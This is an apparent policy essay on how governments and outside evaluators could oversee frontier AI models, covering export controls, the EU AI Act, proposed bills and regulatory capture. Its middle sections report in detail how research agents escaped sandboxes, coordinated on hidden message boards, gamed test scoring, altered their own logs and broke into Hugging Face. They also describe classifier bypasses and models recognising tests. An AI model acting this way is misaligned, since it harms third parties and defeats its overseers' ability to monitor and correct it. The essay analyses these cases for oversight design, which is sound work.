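According to the official who spoke to Axios, the administration first tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release. The model would have to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own security, which might take a few weeks. This anonymous account of the request is the only public one, and Anthropic's version of events doesn't mention it. Hoefer describes another possible motive, based on a single-source report that officials worried a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos and might copy its abilities. Anthropic says nobody in the government raised this with the company.

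Anthropic says the fault Amazon found was minor. Fable's safeguards include classifiers, smaller AI systems that block suspicious requests. Anthropic deliberately set them to block many requests that were probably harmless, as a safety margin, so a prompt that gets past them may still not reach anything dangerous. Anthropic says Amazon's technique stayed within this margin and unlocked routine defensive work but none of Mythos's special abilities.

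The company also tried the same tasks on other models. Less capable ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, identified the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested could reproduce the demonstration of how to exploit the flaw, even Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's small models.

Anthropic is the only source for these results. It is also the only source for the claims that a new classifier blocks Amazon's technique in over 99 percent of cases, and that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's own testers, agreed that its safeguards were "extraordinarily strong". Anthropic's description of the work has some outside support. Hoefer mentions a security researcher who had seen the work and considered it defensive research, and a group of cybersecurity experts who asked the government to reverse its decision. But their opinions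 don't confirm the test results. A weaker model may find a flaw more easily when the tester already knows where it is, and Anthropic doesn't say how much guidance it gave.

The two sides could agree on every test result and still disagree about what to do. Hoefer distinguishes two reasons for controlling a model. One is that the model would let an attacker do something no other available tool can do. If that is the reason for the directive, and if Anthropic's results are right, they count strongly against it, because blocking Fable denied attackers very little. The other reason is that the model has a dangerous capability, in which case it doesn't matter what other models can do.

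A good argument for the second approach is that nobody can recall a capability once it has spread, so a government that waits for proof may act too late. This argument is strongest for published weights. Fable ran on servers where Anthropic could cut off access within hours, so officials could more easily have taken a few days to compare it with other models before acting, though an attacker might have obtained a working exploit in those days and kept it. The second approach is also easier to administer, since officials don't need to know what every other model can do. But nearly every frontier model has some capability that an official could call sensitive, so this approach could justify controls on almost any of them.

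### The directive against the five-part test

The directive worked quickly. Anthropic disagreed with it but complied the same day. Wilfully breaking export controls is a crime, so the government didn't need a kill switch or a cryptographic key. However, the public had already had access to Fable for three days, and users kept anything they had learned from it.

The government's sources of information were weaker. Anthropic had worked with US officials on testing before release for nearly two years, but the government learned of the problem from Amazon, and the directive followed Amazon's report. Amazon had several interests in the outcome because it invests in Anthropic, sells it computing power and builds competing models. Those interests don't make the report wrong, but the government held its detailed review with Anthropic and Amazon only after the models were already off.

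Anthropic also couldn't have looked up beforehand what would get a model blocked. CAISI tests frontier models, but as Hoefer points out, no published standard links specific findings to specific restrictions. Anthropic has since proposed one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score a way around a model's safeguards on four criteria: how much it adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easy it is to find. The first criterion favours Anthropic's side of the June argument, and Amazon's technique would score low on it if Anthropic's tests are right.

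Accountability was the directive's weakest point. The department sent it as an unpublished letter, so most of what the public knows about its scope and reasons is second-hand. The Export Control Reform Act exempts decisions made under it from most of the ordinary law on challenging government agencies in court. Anthropic got the block lifted by negotiating with the department that had imposed it. Under the draft bill that Anthropic has promoted, the department would have had to present its evidence to a judge.

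Even the condition for lifting the controls is unclear. The official told Axios that the model had to stay locked down until the government's own defences were ready, which no change to Fable could achieve. Lutnick's letter referred to safeguards, and the controls ended after Anthropic trained its new classifier. The government may have finished preparing its defences, accepted the classifier as a sufficient safeguard, or changed its mind. Because it hasn't published its reasons, the next developer can't tell what would get controls lifted.

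The independence of the decision is also in doubt. Lutnick works for the President, whose administration was already fighting Anthropic in court. Transformer writes that a licensing regime may be necessary, but calls this one arbitrary and finds it hard to tell whether safety or dislike of the company prompted it. The administration's treatment of OpenAI two weeks later makes it less likely that dislike of Anthropic was the only motive.

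If Anthropic's tests are right, the directive was close to a false refusal, and customers lost a useful model for nineteen days. Some of the disruption continued afterwards, because the new classifier blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. If the official was right, the pause gave the government time to repair its systems, but there is no public record of what it repaired.

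### A request that OpenAI accepted

On 26 June, the day Lutnick relaxed the controls on Mythos, OpenAI announced that it was limiting its new GPT-5.6 models to a small group of vetted partners. The Straits Times' *OpenAI defers public roll-out of GPT‑5.6 as US seeks early access* reports that OpenAI did so at the government's request and had given the authorities details of the partners. The request came from two White House offices, one for cybersecurity and one for science and technology. *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns* (Kundu, 2026) reports that the administration would approve customers case by case, using criteria that remained unclear.

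Sam Altman said that extensive safety testing was "not a bad idea", but that he didn't like the government picking the customers. OpenAI called the arrangement a short-term step and warned against making it permanent. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) reports that the restricted phase lasted two weeks.

This was in several ways a better stop than the directive. It came before public release, so nobody lost a service they depended on, and the partners could use the models in the meantime. But it may have covered too much. OpenAI held back all three versions of GPT-5.6, including the mid-range Terra, which it says performs about as well as GPT-5.5 at half the price. If that is right, limiting Terra only kept attackers from getting similar performance at a lower price.

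*White House asks OpenAI to limit early release of GPT 5.6* (Raj, 2026) describes the request as the first time the US government had sought to limit a frontier model before its public release. If the official quoted by Axios was right, the government had already tried with Anthropic, and OpenAI was only the first to agree. OpenAI had a strong reason to agree, since Anthropic's models had just been unavailable for two weeks. Mondaq describes the voluntary framework as "backed by the threat of immediate imposition of export controls".

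A developer that gives in to a request is also in a weaker legal position than one that receives an order, because it has no decision to appeal and officials don't have to show that any law allows what they asked for. De Mooy suspects that the companies comply because resisting would be worse for them.

### A framework that stayed secret

The agencies had until early August to turn the June order into a working process. The White House completed the framework that month but still had not published it in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. In mid-October, Conner (2026) called the framework a de facto licensing system in *The Many Open Questions* and noted that it was still unclear which models it covered, who had seen it, and whether it stopped developers from sharing models with other governments.

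The scope may also have grown. When Trump signed the order in June, the White House said it was "NOT conducting oversight of all new models". In August a senior NSA official said the agency wanted access to "all" AI models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*). The official didn't name the companies taking part.

The government has good reason to keep its tests secret from developers and attackers, but it can still make other parts of the process public. De Mooy points out that for decades the government has published the encryption key length or chip performance at which export controls apply to a product, while keeping its assessment methods classified. Officials could likewise publish the level of capability or compute that triggers a review, and how long the review may take, without revealing the tests.

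### The European Commission's slower procedure

The European Union has done more of this in advance. Its AI Act imposes binding duties on developers of general-purpose models, and since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce them with fines. The Commission can demand documents from a developer. If these aren't enough to judge whether the developer is complying, or if it is investigating a Europe-wide risk, the Commission can test the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can ask for access beyond what customers get, including source code. A scientific panel of outside experts can prompt an investigation by sending the Commission an alert.

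Article 93 of the Act then allows the Commission to tell the developer to comply with its duties, to reduce a serious risk the tests revealed, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The Commission may first open a "structured dialogue" with the developer. If the developer offers suitable commitments, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter.

The Act calls such a measure a request, but a developer that ignores it faces a fine of up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €40 billion, the maximum is €1.2 billion. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send its preliminary findings to the company and hear the company's reply. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

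This arrangement provides far more accountability than the June directive. A developer can read beforehand what the Commission may ask for, and can challenge a fine in a court that is independent of the Commission. The Commission also has a legal right to the evidence, whereas the US framework depends on an invitation. The Commission's own independence is less clear, since it is a political body that investigates, decides and sets the fine itself.

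The Commission may act too slowly, because document requests, tests and a dialogue could easily take months, and by then the developer might have replaced the model. The Commission can also remove a model only from the European market, so a developer based in California could go on selling it everywhere else. Only a government with authority over the developer or the servers can do what the Commerce Department did in June. The Commission has had the power to fine these developers for only four months, which is too short to judge how firmly it will use that power.

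According to Levi and colleagues, Britain's AI Security Institute has a more established role in testing models before release than the US framework provides, but developers take part voluntarily.

### The Accord and the Super Intelligence Force

On 29 September Trump moved back towards voluntary measures. He and the heads of six technology companies signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's new name for AI. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes four layers of control:

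1. Each company monitors its models during training and use for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and prevents them from getting into systems they shouldn't.
2. An internal team makes sure that these controls work and fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor assesses the same controls.
4. An independent committee of the company's board oversees the internal team and the auditor, and receives their reports.

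None of the layers gives the government a veto. The board committee, as described, oversees and receives reports, which is less power than OpenAI's committee already has. The text says only that it may make sense "over time" to turn the commitments into law.

On 3 December, the companies agreed to form the internal teams and hire the auditors by the end of the month, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Minimum standards for the internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies "will aim" to have their board committees meet by the same day. The deadline for hiring the auditors is therefore a month before the deadline for the minimum standards they would audit against.

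The Accord also commits the companies to meet regularly to set standards, which could produce the shared rules that OpenAI says it wants. But competitors that agree to slow down together may break competition law, and plaintiffs have already sued over the companies' alleged coordination on the pace of development. There would be less of that risk if a government imposed the limit.

On 4 October Trump created the Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, chairs it. The other leaders are the heads of the Federal Trade Commission and the federal personnel office, and the Pentagon's chief technology officer. The Force has 120 days to report. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) counts them from 15 October, when the Force adopted its charter, which would put the deadline on 12 February 2027. The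 Force has asked the President's science advisers to study three areas, one of which is "model control and accountability". It didn't discuss any new laws or rules at its first meeting.

So far the Force has mostly dealt with what companies do after an incident. Clayton told an interviewer that Americans wanted the government to be "the cop on the beat", according to MeriTalk (2026). He gave the example of Anthropic agents that had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the State Department during tests between May and August. The government told Anthropic to help those affected and prevent a repeat. The Force is considering whether to make incident reports mandatory. The government would then know more, especially about internal tests, but a report comes after the incident and doesn't stop anything by itself.

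### Bills that would create a power to block

Trump also signed two executive orders on 29 September, one changing the official term for AI and the other dealing with a government website. Neither concerned licensing. Members of Congress have proposed establishing a veto through a dedicated law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the first three proposals in this table, and Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) covers the last two.

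| Proposal | Who could block | When |
|---|---|---|
| MONITOR Act | Commerce Department | Before release, which would need approval |
| SAFE AI Act (a draft for discussion) | Commerce Secretary | Before internal or external deployment |
| FRONTIER Act | Commerce Secretary | When a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Secretary of Homeland Security | After certain catastrophic incidents |
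| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Head of a new AI agency | Before work on "advanced" AI |

Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the first three. Government evaluators inside the companies would test models before internal use as well as before release, so the bill covers a stage that the June order leaves out. CAISI could also limit how fast a developer's models improve and require meaningful human oversight, which would in effect let it prohibit fully automated AI research. However, most of the provisions would take effect only after 18 months, while the Commerce Secretary's emergency power to halt a model would start almost immediately. For more than a year, the government could therefore halt a model without most of the testing that should inform the decision.

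The FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards, but its emergency power is broad. In the version introduced in June, the Commerce Secretary could suspend a model's development or internal use as well as its deployment. The power requires an imminent catastrophic risk, so it would be hard to use against a fault like the one Amazon found, at least as Anthropic describes the fault.

The AI Kill Switch Act might not cover new models. According to Broadband Breakfast, it applies to systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to train and that earned the operator at least $500 million in the previous year. Fable 5 had been on sale for three days when the government acted. Unless a whole family of models counts as one system under the bill, the most capable model on the market would often be too new to qualify.

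The bill to ban superintelligence would give its new agency the most information and power. *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that developers would need a permit for advanced work and would have to open all their physical and digital infrastructure to the agency. The worst offenders could go to prison for 20 years. The head of the agency would also decide what counts as advanced, and could change the definition as the technology develops. Some flexibility is necessary because a fixed limit on compute soon becomes outdated, but an official who can change the limit at will could use that power to single out one company.

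Representative Pramila Jayapal would license companies as well as models. Under her framework, which she hasn't yet introduced as a bill, Congress would decide whether any AI company valued at $1 billion or more could do business, and would review that decision every ten years. High-risk systems would also need federal approval before release. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) reports that the framework would also bar companies from owning both AI systems and the infrastructure they run on. This would remove the conflict of interest a cloud provider faces when it has to cut off its own models, but it would also break up companies such as Google.

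If Congress created a careful licensing process but left the export powers as they are, an impatient official could still use those powers to bypass it and issue another directive like the one in June. To prevent that, Congress would have to make the licensing process the only way to block a model's release, or hold export controls to the same rules on evidence and appeal.

Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, put the majorities at 56 to 44 in the Senate and at least 259 to 173 in the House. Democrats would normally need four Republican votes to end Senate debate on a bill, and the votes of 11 Republican senators and about 30 Republican representatives to override a veto by Trump. Trump has objected to anything that might hinder the AI industry, as AP reports, though his administration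 has blocked one company's models and chosen another's first customers. Of the three bills that Hashim and colleagues compare, only the SAFE AI Act had a Republican backer in early December.

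## What the body can see, and whether it can act in time

Congress could give officials a veto, but they could use it only against dangers they knew about. In June 2026 the Commerce Department learned of the fault in Fable's safeguards from Amazon. In July, AI agents at OpenAI attacked another company for three days, and OpenAI didn't find out until a week after the attack ended. A body that controlled OpenAI's chips could have stopped those agents, but it would have had no reason to.

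### What the body needs to know

The information a body needs changes as a model moves from planning to use.

| Stage | What the body needs | Who has it now |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | Size and purpose of the planned run | The developer's research managers |
| During training | Compute used, signs of cheating or escape | Training teams; a cloud provider can measure the compute |
| Testing | All results, and the exact version and safeguards tested | The developer and any testers it invites |
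| Internal use | Which models are running, on what work, with what permissions | The developer |
| After release | Misuse, ways around the safeguards, changes to the model | The developer, its customers and outside researchers |
| After an incident | Logs, the models involved, staff to interview | The developer and any victim that investigates |

Most of this information starts with the developer. Customers and victims discover some of it for themselves, but usually after the harm.

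A single item can also mislead a body that doesn't see the others. After the July attack, OpenAI built a test of how readily a model breaks into the computers around it. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that this tendency could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the instructions and software that ChatGPT customers get. A body that saw only the lower result would know little about how the same model behaves in a laboratory with those protections switched off.

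Investigating an incident requires even more access. The Decoder reports that METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, wants outside investigators to be able to run the models involved, read complete records of what the agents did, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour. For the most thorough investigations, METR suggests removing parts of the training data to see whether the behaviour changes, which takes compute as well as access.

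### The Hugging Face incident

In spring and summer 2026, OpenAI was training and testing a model it intended only for internal research. Copies of the model worked as agents, programs that use software tools to carry out a task by themselves. Each agent had a sandbox, an isolated computer that should have kept it away from OpenAI's other systems. Most agents were supposed to work alone and without internet access.

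OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) traces the first signs of the incident to May. On 12 May, an agent that couldn't get a file left a note asking for it on an internal service that supplied software to the sandboxes. Other agents found such notes the next day and began to leave their own. By 26 May, some agents had reached the internet. Around the same time, a team at OpenAI noticed several cases of forbidden internet access and an agent using this improvised message board. Agents broke into Hugging Face 46 days later.

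On 26 June, agents in a test of hacking ability took administrator control of the software service. A monitoring tool raised an alarm the next day. The staff on call traced the activity to the test and saw that the agents were exchanging messages, but advised that nobody needed to stop the activity. The agents continued until their traffic crashed the service on 4 July. Responders then found the takeover, cut off the agents' access and repaired the service. OpenAI restarted its hacking tests on 7 July.

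The leaders handling that repair didn't know about the message board or understand why it mattered, although on-call staff had seen it eight days earlier. The people deciding whether to restart the tests therefore lacked information that others in the company already had.

By the evening of 8 July, the agents had built a second message board. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, estimate that about 1,200 agents used it over the next five days to send more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face, which lasted from 11 to 13 July. No person told them to attack anyone. They were trying to learn how the test's automatic scoring worked so that they could fool it.

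The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and copied four private collections of code. They also broke into OpenAI's systems, where they could read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the company's own security monitoring, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

Hugging Face announced on 16 July that someone had attacked it. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked whether the attack had affected its data. On 19 July another alarm led OpenAI's staff to the agents. On 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files, and Hugging Face confirmed that two of them matched credentials it had already replaced. OpenAI told the public the following day.

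Not For Private Gain points out that the public doesn't know whether OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee had heard about these escapes or had any part in what followed. If the leaders responsible for the July repair hadn't heard about the message board, the committee can't have learned of it from them. The team that noticed the message board in May might have told the committee, but only if that team had a reason and a way to contact the directors.

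The independent account of the attack also has limits. Wijk and Cotra work for METR and Greenblatt for Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. They spent six days at OpenAI, took no payment and received over a thousand unredacted records of agents' work. But they concentrated on 7 to 13 July, so they didn't examine the earlier warnings from training or how OpenAI handled them. The public has only OpenAI's account of who knew what in May and June.

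### When an outside body could have stepped in

The body's earliest real chance to intervene came at the end of May. It would have needed to hear from the team that had noticed the agents' behaviour and to recognise that agents in separate sandboxes were cooperating. It could then have suspended the training runs until OpenAI repaired the sandboxes. However, the team had seen one agent on the message board and some instances of internet access. A body that halted research over every such observation would stop a lot of harmless work, including tests that make models safer.

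The 27 June alarm gave stronger evidence, but OpenAI's staff had that evidence and let the test continue. A body that relied on their summary would probably have agreed with them.

The best opportunity for an independent body to act was between 5 and 7 July. OpenAI already knew that agents had taken over an internal system. Its hacking tests had stopped for the repair, so the body could have refused to let them restart without interrupting anything. If OpenAI had needed its approval for the restart, the body could have asked whether the agents had reached the internet before and who would be watching them this time.

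The second question might have been enough. OpenAI had monitors that read an agent's written reasoning and actions for signs of misbehaviour, but it wasn't running them on these tests. OpenAI calculates that the monitoring system it had in August would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That estimate benefits from hindsight, because OpenAI had improved the monitors using what it learned from the incident. Even so, whether a test is monitored is a simple fact that a body could check beforehand.

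Another clue was that the test plan included 198 tasks, out of 898, that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident. Those tasks made up 93 percent of the ones agents discussed on the message board. A reviewer could have asked what a very persistent agent would do when it couldn't succeed honestly.

Controlling compute would not have revealed any of this. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in these tests, and a record of chip use couldn't have distinguished the 700 attackers from the rest. Waiting for a time-limited licence to expire would also have been slow. If the body had renewed a weekly licence on the morning of 5 July, before it heard about the takeover, the chips could have kept running until 12 July, a day after the attack began. The body would have needed the power to suspend a single test or model immediately.

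The body would also have needed to know where every copy was running. OpenAI reported on 23 July that it had shut down all work using that family of models, then found and shut down another version on 29 July. An outsider without the company's records would hardly have found it sooner.

A duty to report incidents helps only if the deadline is short. Anthropic has proposed that developers report serious security incidents to a government agency within 15 days, according to The Decoder. If OpenAI had counted the 15 days from 5 July, when it discovered the takeover, its report would have been due on 20 July, the day it found out about the attack itself. If it had counted from the alarm on 27 June, the report would have been due on 12 July, the second day of the attack. A deadline of 48 hours from 5 July would have given the body a few days to act before the attack, if OpenAI had classed the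 takeover as serious.

### Testing a finished model

METR (2026) published its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol on 26 June, the day the agents took over OpenAI's software service. Sol was one of the two models that later attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI had given METR remote access to the finished model, to a version without the usual safeguards and to the model's unedited reasoning. It had also answered METR's questions about its practices. METR worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve what METR published.

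METR had more access than outside testers usually get, but it still could not see what Sol's copies were doing in OpenAI's internal tests. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, because the trouble began much earlier in development. Apollo has an interest in this conclusion, since it sells tests for deceptive behaviour in models and wants to become an embedded evaluator. But the dates support the conclusion, and the internal research model that drove most of the attack would never have reached a pre-release test, because OpenAI didn't plan to release it.

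The government institutes have mostly tested finished or nearly finished models too. Britain's AI Security Institute and its US counterpart, CAISI, both then under different names, jointly tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet before Anthropic released it in October 2024. They tested its abilities in biology, hacking and software development, and how well its safeguards worked. Anthropic could use the results when deciding whether to release the model, but the institutes didn't publish them until about four weeks after the release.

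In September 2025, OpenAI described later work with both institutes. It gave the British testers prototypes of its safeguards and versions of its models that would comply with requests they normally refuse. The testers sent back more than a dozen reports of weaknesses in its protections against biological misuse. CAISI found two previously unknown security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. An attack that combined them worked about half the time, and OpenAI says it fixed them within one business day. Testers who can talk to engineers can therefore get a fault repaired even if they have no power to block a release.

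Both institutes test models at the developer's invitation, but the American one is closer to the power to block because it is part of the Commerce Department, which issued the June directive. It can also draw on the intelligence agencies' knowledge of attackers. The British institute can advise a developer in California but can't stop it from releasing a model. Neither has a general right to inspect training or internal use, and in May 2026 such a right would have been more useful than another test of a finished model.

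### Evaluators inside the company

Amodei's proposal for embedded evaluators is meant to fill that gap. On 12 September, the day it appeared, Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. By December both companies had started, on rather different terms.

Anthropic announced on 15 October that a team from METR had begun work. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have company computers, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged material or the design of the model. Anthropic can't veto their findings, but it can remove narrowly defined kinds of information. METR can publicly object to a removal without revealing what was removed.

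METR has the highest of Anthropic's three levels of access. Evaluators at the middle level see less but, like METR, can publish without approval. Those at the lowest level investigate a narrow question and need Anthropic's permission to publish. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological threats, is at the lowest level and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic also chose the consultancy Accenture, which it pays directly and already does business with, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*.

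OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. The four organisations will look mainly at training and internal use. METR will search for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, including failures that the company's own monitors missed. Apollo will have six people working within OpenAI for four months to study whether OpenAI's models could secretly work against the company and whether its safeguards would detect this.

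Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of organisations but argues that the terms fall short of what Altman promised. OpenAI gives each organisation the access it needs for an agreed assessment, which is less than an employee has. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling the White House Accord and didn't mention Altman's pledge. He is right that the two commitments differ, although OpenAI calls this a first phase and may widen access later.

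Under its terms with OpenAI, Apollo can't publish what it learns from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so. If an engineer had mentioned informally in May that some agents were getting onto the internet, Apollo could have looked for the records. But if those records were outside the agreed assessment and OpenAI wouldn't confirm the account, Apollo could have told the public only that OpenAI had declined to confirm something. It is reasonable to protect the company from published gossip this way. The same rule would be a bad one for confidential reports to a body with a veto, because that body could investigate before anything became public.

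*An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026) says the company wants to close the gap between what evaluators understand about its systems and what it understands itself. Closing that gap would not have been enough at OpenAI in early July, when the leaders in charge misunderstood what was happening. Evaluators who relied on those leaders would have made the same mistake. To understand more than the leaders did, they would have had to talk to several teams and read the records themselves.

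Without a veto, an evaluator who had objected to restarting the tests on 7 July could only have argued with managers and later published the disagreement. Even the 72-hour reporting duty in Anthropic's draft bill covers only an imminent catastrophic risk, and few people would have described a compromised software service that way at the time.

### Time to check against time to build

Rosenbacke and colleagues want each developer to publish how long it takes to build a system and how long it takes to check one. They call these two clocks, and worry that building is getting faster while checking isn't.

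OpenAI's recent releases give an idea of the first clock. The company announced the limited release of GPT-5.6 on 26 June and began to release GPT-6 Astra 69 days later, on 3 September. It planned GPT-6.1 Astra for October, 28 to 58 days later. A 30-day review, the limit in the June executive order, would take up 43 percent of the first interval. It would take up about half of the second if GPT-6.1 Astra had come out at the end of October, and would last longer than the interval if the model had come out on 1 October.

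Reviews of this length don't have to make releases less frequent. If a developer submits a model every 69 days and waits 30 days each time, it still releases one every 69 days, just 30 days later. But the body needs enough staff to keep up. Five developers on that schedule would create 150 days of review work every 69 days, which would take three full teams. If the intervals halved, it would take five teams. A body with a fixed staff would either keep safe models waiting or approve some models after only a quick look.

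Unless internal use requires a permit, the developer can also use the submitted model during the review. If the body refuses the model on day 30, the developer may already have used it for a month to help build its successor.

A 30-day review is far too slow for responding to an incident. The agents at OpenAI rebuilt their message board on 8 July and broke into Hugging Face on 11 July. If the body had opened a review on 8 July, it would have decided on 7 August.

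For events this fast, the body has to decide in advance what will trigger a stop. Rosenbacke and colleagues compare this to stock exchanges, which halt trading when prices move by a preset amount. OpenAI has adopted a version of this idea for its most severe alarms, where staff should now pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. It eventually wants to automate these shutdowns. An outside body could set the conditions for the pause, receive every alarm at the same time as the company, and decide when the work may restart.

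The pause has to be narrow, or false alarms will make it too disruptive. Suppose a developer runs 20,000 agents a day and its monitor wrongly raises a severe alarm for one in every 5,000. That makes four false alarms a day. Pausing only those four agents for an hour each would barely affect the developer's work, but pausing the whole cluster for an hour each time would take away a sixth of its computing time. Managers would soon find reasons to make the monitor less sensitive, so changes to it should also require the body's approval.

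### When the model shapes the evidence

Reading the 70,000 messages and files from the agents' board at one every ten seconds would take a person about 194 hours, or nearly five working weeks. Wijk and colleagues therefore sorted the messages with an automated classifier. The classifier was especially unreliable at distinguishing direct attempts to trick the test's scoring from attempts to alter the agents' logs, so they combined the two categories. As records grow, any overseer will face this problem and will increasingly rely on other software to see what a developer's agents are doing.

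The records themselves may be false. At least a fifth of the agents that Wijk and colleagues studied showed clear interest in tampering with the record of their own actions. Some developed ways to make it look as though they had run a different command. About 7 percent of the records examined contained such substitutions, all on a small scale. In the cases the investigators saw, the agents reasoned about deceiving the automatic scorer, not people. But a false log would also mislead a human inspector, so a body needs logs that the agents cannot change.

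Tests can also mislead if a model recognises them and behaves better than it would in ordinary use. Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, gave models 1,000 prompts and records, some from tests and some from real use, and asked how likely each was to be a test. If you picked one test and one real case at random, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, would rate the test as more likely to be a test 83 percent of the time, compared with 92 percent for the human comparison group and 50 percent for guessing. Developers have since replaced these models with more capable ones. Recognising a test doesn't prove that a model will behave differently in it, but it makes a clean result less convincing. Records of ordinary internal use would be harder to dismiss, which is another reason a body needs them.

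Models may also write the reports that the body reads. OpenAI already uses its own models to look for weaknesses in its infrastructure, and a developer in a hurry could easily have a model draft the safety case for that model's successor. The draft might contain unintended errors that favor the developer, since managers are more likely to correct mistakes that make the product look worse than ones that make it look better.

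There is good evidence that AI systems can change people's minds. Hackenburg and colleagues (June 2026) compared AI systems with champion debaters and professional canvassers in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, a preprint from Britain's AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford. The AI systems were more persuasive than the debaters and nearly three times as effective as the canvassers at getting people to donate real money.

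An earlier experiment helps explain how models persuade people. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had nearly 77,000 people in Britain discuss political questions with 19 models. Extra training for persuasion made the models up to 51 percent more persuasive, and instructions on how to argue made them up to 27 percent more persuasive. Models persuaded best when they included many factual claims in their answers, but the methods that made them more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate.

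These experiments involved members of the public chatting about politics, and didn't measure whether a model could talk a safety reviewer into approving something dangerous. Reviewers have more expertise, colleagues to consult and time to check. But they expect to receive long reports full of plausible technical claims, and checking each claim takes much longer than generating it. A team with 30 days to review a 400-page submission would have to take most of it on trust.

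AI reviewers save time, but they can be persuaded too. During the attack on Hugging Face, one agent hesitated to run unauthorised code on the company's servers. Another posted "GO" and a six-minute deadline, and the first agent treated this as permission and continued. A body that relies on an AI reviewer should therefore limit how the model under review can communicate with the reviewer, and have people check a random sample of the reviewer's approvals against the original logs.

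## How developers can win over the body that checks them

An oversight body can spot a danger in time and still keep quiet because its examiners hope to work for the developer one day or have come to see things as the developer's engineers do. Capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the interests of those it regulates, seldom involves a crime, and the officials may sincerely think they are doing their job.

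*The Politics of Government Decision-Making* (Laffont and Tirole, 1988) describes how a firm can influence the officials who regulate it. Bribes are uncommon. More often, officials hope for a later job with the firm or its lawyers. The paper quotes a former US assistant secretary of defense, who observed that an officer who controls a contractor too firmly may damage his chances of a second career. Friendships also make officials lenient. A firm can also influence an agency by not criticising it in public, or by funding the campaigns of politicians who have power over the agency.

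Shared training can have a similar effect without any favours. Examiners who studied in the same departments as a developer's engineers, and read the same papers, will tend to agree with them about which risks are serious. They may dismiss a worry that an outsider would pursue.

The body may also depend on the developer for data and expertise. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) points out that policymakers who recognise their ignorance turn to people with technical knowledge, many of whom work for the companies with the most at stake. It lists three conditions that make capture more likely, all of which AI meets: rapid innovation, an industry that knows far more than its regulator, and resources concentrated in a few firms.

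### Why a small industry can outweigh the public

George Stigler made the standard economic argument in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971). He claimed that, as a rule, an industry acquires its regulation and benefits from it. He argued that this happens because a policy can cost the public a lot in total but very little per person, while the gains go to a few firms that each have good reason to fight for them.

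Stigler's example is the limit on oil imports, which he says cost American consumers $5 billion a year or more. That was about $25 for each of roughly 200 million Americans. Hardly anyone would study oil policy or change their vote over $25, but a refinery that stood to lose its share of the benefit would hire lobbyists and support friendly candidates.

Stigler argued that the oil industry didn't simply seek cash from the government because cash would have attracted new refineries, and the existing ones would have had to share it. He therefore expected any industry with enough political power to try to keep newcomers out. When he wrote, the board that regulated US airlines had not allowed a single new major carrier since its creation in 1938. In the early 1930s, Texas and Louisiana limited trucks to 7,000 pounds if they served two or more railway stations, and so competed with the railways,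 but let them carry 14,000 pounds if they served only one.

A captured AI licensing body could approve an established developer's dangerous model and refuse a newcomer's safe one. It could also set testing requirements that only the largest companies can afford. OpenAI may be sincere when it asks for shared standards, but a company that wanted to burden smaller rivals would ask for the same thing.

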